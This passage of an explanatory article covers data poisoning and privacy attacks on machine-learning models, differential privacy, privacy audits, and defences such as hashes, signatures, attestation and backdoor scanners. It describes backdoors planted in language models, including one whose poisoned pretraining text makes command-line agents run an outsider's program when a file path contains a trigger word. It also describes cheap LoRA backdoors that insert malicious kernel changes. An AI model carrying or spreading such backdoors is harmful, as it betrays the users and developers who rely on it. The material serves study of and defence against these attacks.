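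|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 6 | 40% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum ε from an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. The membership attack by Tramèr and colleagues identified 7% of members without poison and 59% with it, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If δ = 0 and sampling error is ignored, a training algorithm that allows these rates must have an ε of at least ln(70) ≈ 4.2 without poison and ln(590) ≈ 6.4 with it. These values only illustrate the scale of the leakage, since the models had no differential privacy guarantee.

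The definition also limits extraction. If a six-digit code appears in only one record, an attacker who makes 230 guesses has a 0.023% chance of finding it from a model trained without that record. With ε = 1, including the record can raise the chance to at most 0.063%, plus δ. Without differential privacy, the strongest poisoning attack by Tramèr and colleagues found half the codes with that many guesses.

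### Training with clipping and noise

The most popular way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a random batch of records.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed maximum. This is called clipping.
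3. It adds up the gradients, then adds random noise from a bell curve whose width is proportional to the maximum.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.

Suppose three records have gradients of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.3 for some weight, and an attacker has turned a fourth, the target, into an outlier with a gradient of 25. Without clipping, including the target changes the sum of the gradients from 0.1 to 25.1. If gradients are clipped to a maximum size of 1, the sum changes only from 0.1 to 1.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would often change the sum by more than that, which hides the target's remaining influence.

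Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so ε for the whole run depends on how the values for each step are combined. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that simply adding them gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate network. Researchers have since used better mathematics to prove values below 10 for the same algorithm.

These proofs assume a very powerful attacker. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting in which the attacker sees the model after every step and can insert any gradient, and only the noise and the choice of batches stay secret. The proofs also hold for any starting weights, as long as whoever supplied them had no access to the private data. The guarantee can therefore hold even when someone has tampered with the data and the starting weights, but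 it still requires that nobody has tampered with the code or the source of randomness.

The protection usually reduces accuracy. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8 that reached 79% on test images. The unprotected models in *Truth Serum* reached about 92%, although the two sets of experiments used different training settings.

### Clipping without noise

Tramèr and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test a simpler defence that needs less computation. It limits each record's loss instead of its gradient and adds no noise.

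Limiting the loss to 1 made the targeted poisoning attack much weaker. One mislabelled copy of the target still helped the attacker, but further copies made the attack worse at low false-positive rates, because the loss on the genuine record could no longer grow enough to counteract them. The ordinary attack on unpoisoned models worked almost as well as before, and the limit had no effect on the attack in which one of two partners gives all its images the same label.

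With a much stricter limit of 0.001, the ordinary attack did little better than guessing. Poisoning could still triple the attack's success at low false-positive rates, and test accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, or about 45% more errors. Strict limits failed differently against the dishonest partner, because under them the poison severely reduced the model's accuracy.

Clipping gradients without adding noise doesn't guarantee privacy. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 models with an added blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it. The model's loss on that image usually revealed whether it had been in the training data. Even with the strictest clipping they tried, they estimated ε was at least 23.4, which is too high to give any useful protection.

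### Several records about one person

The basic guarantee protects one record, but a patient may have several X-rays in the archive. If two datasets differ by k records, the limit becomes

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

When ε = 1 and each patient has five X-rays, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could identify up to 14.8% of patients, plus a fraction of about 86δ. With ten X-rays each, the formula allows almost perfect identification.

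Here k counts only the patient's own records. An attacker's poisoned records don't count, because they are in the training data whether or not the patient's are. A developer can give stronger protection by treating all of a person's records as one unit, but training then has to limit their combined influence, which usually takes more noise. The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears in other people's records, such as a phone number that 20 colleagues have copied into their emails, and grouping records by author would not solve this.

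Demelius and colleagues stress that a claim of differential privacy means little unless it states both ε and what counts as one record.

Differential privacy also allows a model to reveal facts about a whole group. If a hospital model shows that a disease is common in a village, people may draw conclusions about a villager who was never a patient. Removing any one patient's record would hardly change what the model shows. Proportions, such as the share of negative emails in a large dataset, get no useful protection either, because k, the number of records that differ, would be in the hundreds.

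### Limits on what poison can change

The formula for k records also limits how far poison can change a model's behaviour. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) consider an attacker who knows all the training data and can change, add or delete up to k records. The attacker wants to reduce some cost, such as the distance between the trained model and a model the attacker prefers. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, then

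expected cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost before poisoning

The proof changes one record at a time, and each change can reduce the expected cost by a factor of at most e^ε. To divide the cost by τ, the attacker therefore has to change at least ln(τ)/ε records. Reducing it to a tenth takes at least 24 records if ε = 0.1 and at least three if ε = 1. Similarly, an attacker who changes k records to increase the model's loss can multiply the expected loss by at most e^(kε).

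This protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Even with ε = 0.1, the 250 documents used to plant backdoors in language models would give a factor of about 70 billion. When δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker still, and an attacker who changes enough records might reduce the cost to zero. The same ε can therefore strongly protect one person's record, however much of the data is poisoned, while hardly limiting how much hundreds of poisoned records change the model's predictions.

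Ma and colleagues attacked simple models trained with differential privacy. One model, trained with ε = 0.1 on data from 310 orthopaedic patients, predicted whether a patient's vertebrae were abnormal. An attacker who changed up to 100 records could push the model towards classifying ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. In a test on artificial data, changing only 10 of 317 records had little effect.

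The damage from the attacks stayed below the formula's limit but came closer to it as ε increased. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether better attacks would reach the limit or whether it is higher than any attack could achieve.

### Why auditors poison the data

A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and a successful attack gives a lower bound. Auditors train many models with and without a chosen record, measure how well a test distinguishes the two groups, and calculate the smallest ε that would allow this result. An ordinary record may barely affect the model, so testing it reveals little about how much a more unusual record could leak. The guarantee covers every record, so auditors can choose the worst one they can construct.

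Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used poisoning for this purpose in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They added k copies of a poisoned record to the data. If a test flags a share p of the models trained with the poison and a share q of those trained without it, then with δ = 0

ε ≥ ln(p/q)/k

With p and q adjusted for sampling error, even a perfect test on 500 models of each kind can show with 99% confidence only that ε is at least 4.54.

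Existing backdoor attacks worked poorly as privacy audits because they relied on large gradients, which clipping shortens. On a simplified set of clothing images, one such attack gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even when training added no noise and so had no privacy guarantee. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea instead placed their poison in the direction in which the data vary least, where even a small change is easier to detect. On shopping records with a guaranteed ε of 4, their attack gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary membership attack.

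Random starting weights made the poison harder to detect. On the clothing images, also with a guaranteed ε of 4, the highest lower bound on ε was 0.89 with fixed starting weights, 0.54 with the usual amount of randomness and 0.18 with twice that amount. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% in every case. The proofs for DP-SGD don't account for this extra protection, and an attacker who supplies the starting weights can remove it.

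Later audits gave the attacker more power. The attacks in *Adversary Instantiation* ranged from an ordinary membership test to one in which the attacker chose the whole dataset. For the strongest attack, Nasr and colleagues used data that the untrained network already labelled correctly and set the learning rate to zero, so that other records would not obscure the attacker's gradient. Differential privacy has to hold even in this case, although no developer would train a model this way. The resulting lower bound on ε was close to the guaranteed value, so better mathematics alone cannot prove a much lower ε for the same algorithm.

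Their 2023 audit came nearly as close on ordinary datasets by using the fact that the noise follows a bell curve. It needed only two training runs, but the auditor had to insert gradients and see every update. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that an auditor without this access can still find substantial leakage by choosing the worst possible starting weights.

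| What the auditor could do | Data | Promised ε | Lower bound found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test an ordinary record on the final model | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 | Nasr and colleagues, 2021 |
| Add a blank or mislabelled image and test the final model | CIFAR-10 | 8 | About 1.6 | Nasr and colleagues, 2023 |
| Choose the starting weights and test the final model | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.96 | Annamalai and De Cristofaro |
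| Insert gradients and see every update | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 7.09 | Nasr and colleagues, 2023 |
| Choose the whole dataset, insert gradients and see every update | Chosen by the auditor | 4 | 3.6 | Nasr and colleagues, 2021 |

The audits used different networks and methods, so their lower bounds are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that leakage is far below the promised ε partly because of limits on what the attacker can control. Some researchers have accepted an ε as high as 100,000 because the attacks they tried failed. At that value, an attacker could identify every member without violating the guarantee, so any real protection has to come from the attacker's limited access or skill.

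Like canary tests, these audits measure only how much a model reveals about the inserted record. A low result doesn't show how much an unprotected model would reveal about other people's records after poisoning.

### Mistakes in code and noise

The guarantee applies to a program only if the program does what the proof assumes. Malicious code can simply leave out the noise, and honest programmers can make mistakes with similar effects. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues deliberately introduced three such mistakes into a program that claimed an ε of 1.27 for a single training step:

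- The program averaged the gradients before clipping them, so one record could still dominate the average. The audit showed that the true ε was above 35.
- The program could generate only 100 different patterns of noise. The new audit detected this, but several older ones did not. A similar mistake, which reused random numbers, had appeared in the official example of private training for JAX, a software library from Google.
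- The program added too little noise. The new audit noticed when the true ε was only 1.57, while the older audits missed it even at 2.17.

An audit of single steps can miss other faults, and would probably not detect a program that chose its batches unfairly. Passing an audit can't prove that the code is correct, and a dishonest programmer could write code that behaves properly only during an audit.

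### Audits and private training for larger models

Training thousands of copies of a large model takes too much compute, so newer audits insert many canaries into a single training run and compare them with similar records they left out. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to design canary images that audits can detect more easily. At higher values of ε, these images gave stronger lower bounds than random or mislabelled ones. The improvement was less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of what the model has memorized.

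The strangest text does not always make the best canary for a language model, because the few weights that LoRA trains may be unable to memorize a string of random tokens. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* instead uses a language model to write unusual but mostly coherent emails as canaries. In tests on a model with 12 billion parameters, the best canaries were stranger when LoRA trained more weights. Auditors can also insert several copies of each canary to test how well a model protects a secret that appears in several records.

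The same work audits synthetic data, which some organizations release in place of a model trained on private records. The auditor trains a second model on the synthetic text and checks whether it assigns higher probability to the original canaries than to similar text that was never in the private data. This check can reveal canaries even when the synthetic text doesn't repeat them. If the model that generated the synthetic text had a differential privacy guarantee, the guarantee would also cover the text, because processing a private model's output can't weaken it. The main tests used models without a differential privacy guarantee.

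*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites evidence that models with the same ε guarantee can leak very different amounts in practice, depending on their training settings. An audit can help a developer choose between those settings.

Developers also must decide which stages of training to protect. Many apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger pretraining dataset unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. It presents a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the beginning on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. Private pretraining limits what a poisoner can learn about any one protected unit of the pretraining data, but a secret that appears on many web pages gets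 weaker protection.

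## Whether real training processes are clean, and how to check

Differential privacy limits leakage even when an attacker has poisoned the data, but most models have no such guarantee. For these models, the result of an ordinary privacy evaluation depends on whether training was clean. The table covers four common settings and shows which of the five conditions a developer could reasonably assume in each without special checks.

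| Setting | Data | Code | Starting weights | Randomness | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital using its own records | Doubtful, because many staff can add records | Plausible if engineers review it | Plausible if random | Plausible | Plausible until staff add new records for retraining |
| A language model trained on scraped web pages | Not plausible | Plausible, except for insiders | Plausible if random | Plausible, except for insiders | Doubtful if the model later learns from users |
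| Two companies pooling data under encryption | Each can vouch only for its own | Plausible if both review it | Plausible if both generate them together | Plausible if both contribute to it | Plausible, because the protocol enforces the agreed steps |
| A firm fine-tuning downloaded weights | Plausible if the firm controls its records | Doubtful if it runs the publisher's code | The firm cannot tell | Plausible | Plausible |

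### A hospital and its own records

Outsiders usually have little access to a hospital's archive, and evidence from other industries suggests that such limits are common. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that access to training data was often restricted, and concluded that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter unrealistically large shares of it. They point out that an attacker who can reach 1% of a company's data has too little for most published attacks.

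However, 1% is more than enough for some privacy attacks. That share of a million X-rays would be 10,000 images, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used eight mislabelled copies of each target. Grosse and colleagues list what each type of attack requires, and for membership inference they do not include the ability to alter training data. Their conclusion about unrealistic shares therefore concerns backdoors and attacks on accuracy.

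The survey is also several years old, and the researchers recruited participants through social media, professional networks and their own contacts. Grosse and colleagues caution that it is only an initial look at vulnerabilities from public access, and that the real risks may be greater.

A hospital's own staff are the greater risk, but the hospital can check the images they add against records it already keeps, such as appointments and doctors' requests. If the technician uploads 50 copies of a politician's X-ray, no records will match them. This check would catch invented scans but miss a false label on a genuine one.

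### Routes into web-scale data

A developer who trains on scraped web pages cannot assume that the data are clean, since anyone can publish a page. Until 2023, it was less clear how an attacker could make sure that a particular dataset included the poison. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do it.

The first attack works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainer made the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the listed addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different data.

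"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) describes a 2022 search of ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.02% to 0.79% of the data, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

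The attacker cannot change the captions, but this is only a modest obstacle. Someone who buys an address listed as a picture of one celebrity can put another person's photograph there, creating a mislabelled record. In principle, an attacker could use eight such addresses to add eight mislabelled copies of a target photograph, although the 2023 work was not designed to study privacy attacks.

The second method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from regular copies of a website. Wikipedia's editors typically reverse vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably not reach a training set. But Wikipedia's official copying process visited articles in a predictable order, and an attacker could work out to the minute when it would reach a given page. An edit made just before that moment stays in the copy even if an editor soon reverses it.

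These prices are from 2022 and 2023, and some of the weaknesses have since changed. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. Six of the datasets adopted integrity checks. The researchers also warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or waiting for moderators to review recent edits. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

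Other findings make the web look less safe than it did in 2023. Carlini and colleagues compared how much of the data an attacker could poison with the 0.01% that some attacks needed, but Souly and colleagues later planted simple backdoors using 250 documents, across datasets of very different sizes. Later training on clean data also does not seem to reliably remove what a model learned from poisoned pages. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then trained the models to act as command-line agents using only clean data, partly through reinforcement learning.

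The poison looked like the notes programmers write when they change code. It taught the model to produce a command that runs an outsider's program whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". For 92.7% of the test prompts, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt and attempt had the same chance, a single attempt would succeed only about 8% of the time. The researchers recorded no false alarms on ordinary requests.

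These results show that a developer cannot rule out poisoned text just because the dataset is large or the fine-tuning is clean. They do not show that poisoned web pages can make a large model reveal private records. The privacy attacks on language models described earlier used much smaller training sets, and a secret in a huge web crawl may be harder to expose.

### Poison Fountain

Some people now openly try to poison web data. The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to corrupted training data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizers want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. An anonymous source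 told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies.

The launch shows that somebody has the motive and is willing to try, but it is not evidence that the campaign has harmed a model. Landymore wrote that it remained to be seen how many sites would join and whether companies could easily filter the data out. Two facts suggest that the effect will be small. The campaign aims to make models worse in general, which usually takes a sizeable share of the data, and the web already contains a lot of buggy code that nobody wrote as an attack.

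False web pages can also affect a chatbot's answers without affecting its training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who published a made-up ranking of reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. That is too fast for normal retraining, so the chatbots probably found the page through a web search. If so, the incident is little evidence of whether their training was clean.

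### Two companies and an encrypted protocol

Secure multiparty computation can stop two companies from departing from an agreed calculation, but it cannot stop either from supplying false records. Suppose the companies want the average of three numbers. One holds 2 and 4, and the other holds 3 but submits 30. The protocol correctly averages the numbers it received and returns 12, but the true average is 3. A cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct would be valid whether the second company submitted 3 or 30.

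Encryption also makes poisoning harder to notice, because neither company can look at the other's records. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a dishonest partner can use false labels to increase leakage from the other's data. The companies could reject impossible values, but a false value such as 30 may fall within the possible range.

A better protection is to make each company commit to its data before training by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint that it cannot later match to different records. If one company later suspects poisoning, an independent auditor can compare the other's committed records with its invoices or original emails. A dishonest company can still submit poisoned data, but it risks getting caught. The companies can also include differential privacy in the agreed calculation, which protects each of an honest company's records whatever the other company submits.

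### Downloaded weights and the $100 backdoor

A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model may know its own records well but know almost nothing about the starting weights. In July 2026, several outlets reported that someone could tamper with such weights cheaply. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, wrote that a researcher had poisoned a model for under $100 in about an hour.

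ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an index of security news, traces the story to an article in The Register on 16 July. The researcher was Katie Paxton-Fear, whom TechNews 科技新報's *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She fine-tuned an existing model on ten malicious examples to make it run an outsider's code.

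The price covers only altering a copy of a model, as Paxton-Fear did. An attacker would still have to persuade people to download it. She did not poison the original developer's training data, though some readers of the headlines may have assumed she did. The experiment was not about privacy, but Wen et al. and Feng and Tramèr have shown that altered starting weights can expose the records a victim later uses for fine-tuning.

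Other demonstrations suggest that the low cost was not unusual. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher used LoRA to plant a backdoor in five open models, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours per model on one graphics processor. The models behaved normally on other tasks but inserted a malicious change every time they edited the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) also warns that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious code.

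### Known incidents

Attacks on the code that surrounds models are much better documented than poisoned weights. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most 0.04%. Such code can take over the computer that loads the model, and it violates the condition of honest code even if the weights are harmless.

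In July 2026, an attacker who used AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes from the investigators' account of how they analysed the attack. Such a break-in could let an intruder replace weights or datasets, but it is not evidence that anyone did.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be for ordinary malware, because investigators have no reliable way to find a well-hidden backdoor. Poison that only increases leakage may be even harder to notice, since victims might never learn how someone obtained their information.

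### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one pixel of an image gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the maintainer of a dataset publishes a hash for each image, developers can stop split-view poisoning by discarding any image that no longer matches its hash.

Checking hashes does not detect images that were already poisoned when the maintainer made the list. Similarly, a matching hash for a text crawl shows that the developer has the same pages as everybody else, but an attacker may have written some of them. Hashes also change when a website harmlessly resizes or compresses a picture, so strict checking can make a developer discard some clean data.

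A digital signature also identifies the publisher, by proving that the holder of a secret key approved exactly these weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that this largely solves the problem of tampered copies. An altered model has a different hash, so a firm that accepts only the hash of the official release would reject a copy like Paxton-Fear's. That seems right, but these checks don't protect the firm if the official publisher is dishonest or trained on poisoned data.

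Signed provenance goes further and records how the publisher produced a file, including which source files and build system it used. But it can't show who was controlling the system that published the file. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a June 2026 attack in which the attackers behind a worm called Miasma hijacked the credentials that an automated system used to publish software. They then released malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name, with valid provenance signatures. These were ordinary software packages, but a model publisher who relies on the same kind of automated system could have the same problem.

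### Filters and backdoor scanners

Filters examine the data itself, so they can find poison that arrived through an approved route. But filtering shows only that the remaining records don't have the features the filter searches for, so clean-label poison and carefully chosen values can pass.

A developer could search the training data for patterns left by known attacks, such as several nearly identical images with the same unexpected label, groups of records that differ in one sensitive field, or many passages with the same beginning and different numbers at the end. This search takes little effort and might have caught the simplest attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. An attacker who knows about it can use less similar records, though this would probably make the attack less successful. The search will also flag legitimate data, since a hospital may have many similar X-rays of one patient.

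Scanning the weights is harder. Malware scanners look for harmful code, but a backdoor is a pattern in billions of numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties that backdoored language models tend to share and bases a scanner on them. flyingpenguin points to another promising result, in which Anthropic's researchers used a model's internal activity to distinguish backdoored from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

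Those researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the result may not apply to an unknown attacker's backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports tests on a few hundred models and raises a related concern. Researchers usually plant test backdoors with a small amount of fine-tuning and a fixed trigger phrase, and the essay argues that developers would be unlikely to deploy a model with such a crude backdoor. A scanner that finds these backdoors could still miss more careful ones, or weights like those of Wen and colleagues, which had no trigger.

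### Attested hardware and proofs of training

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Before the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called attestation. A hospital that outsources its training could use attestation to confirm that the contractor ran the code the hospital had approved, with the expected starting weights and data.

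The hospital then has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody with physical access has broken the chip's protection. It also has to read the approved code carefully, because attestation would also succeed for a program that hides records in the weights.

A cryptographic proof of training removes the need to trust the hardware. The trainer commits to the data and then proves that running the agreed algorithm on that data gives the finished model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can check this without seeing any records. The main drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself.

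Anyone with the data and enough computing power can also repeat the training. flyingpenguin recommends this, comparing it to a method for exposing tampered compilers, the programs that turn source code into software. Repeating the training can reveal that the original trainer changed the code or the weights. But small differences in hardware can change the result slightly, and a hospital cannot publish its patients' records for others to use.

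All three methods have the same gap as the encrypted protocol. They show that a model came from certain data, but not who wrote the data or why. If the technician's 50 X-rays are in the archive, the attestation will be genuine, the proof will be valid, and anyone who repeats the training will get a model with the same leak.

These methods are more useful in combination with differential privacy, which works only if the code runs as specified and the noise is properly random. Attestation or a proof can show that the program clipped the gradients and added the noise, provided the trainer could not choose the random numbers. The combination could protect a record even if the developer trusts neither the contributors nor the contractor, but it lowers accuracy and requires more computation.

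### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of "pre-trained components used in training". The same paragraph also lists confidentiality attacks, but it does not require developers to test what such an attack could achieve on a poisoned model. A hospital could therefore treat poisoning and confidentiality attacks as separate problems and still appear to have covered both.

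The duty would probably apply to the pneumonia model, because AI in medical devices that need outside approval counts as high-risk. It would not usually apply to a spam filter that two companies train on their emails. The providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to maintain adequate cybersecurity, but that article does not mention poisoning.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so developers need to check which date now applies to their system.

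Guidance from security agencies is more specific about methods, though it is not binding. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice on protecting the data used in AI. It covers split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and recommends that organizations track where data came from, verify hashes and use digital signatures. A hospital that followed this advice would be much better protected against outsiders who alter its files, but it would still need another way to catch a technician who adds false records through the normal upload system.
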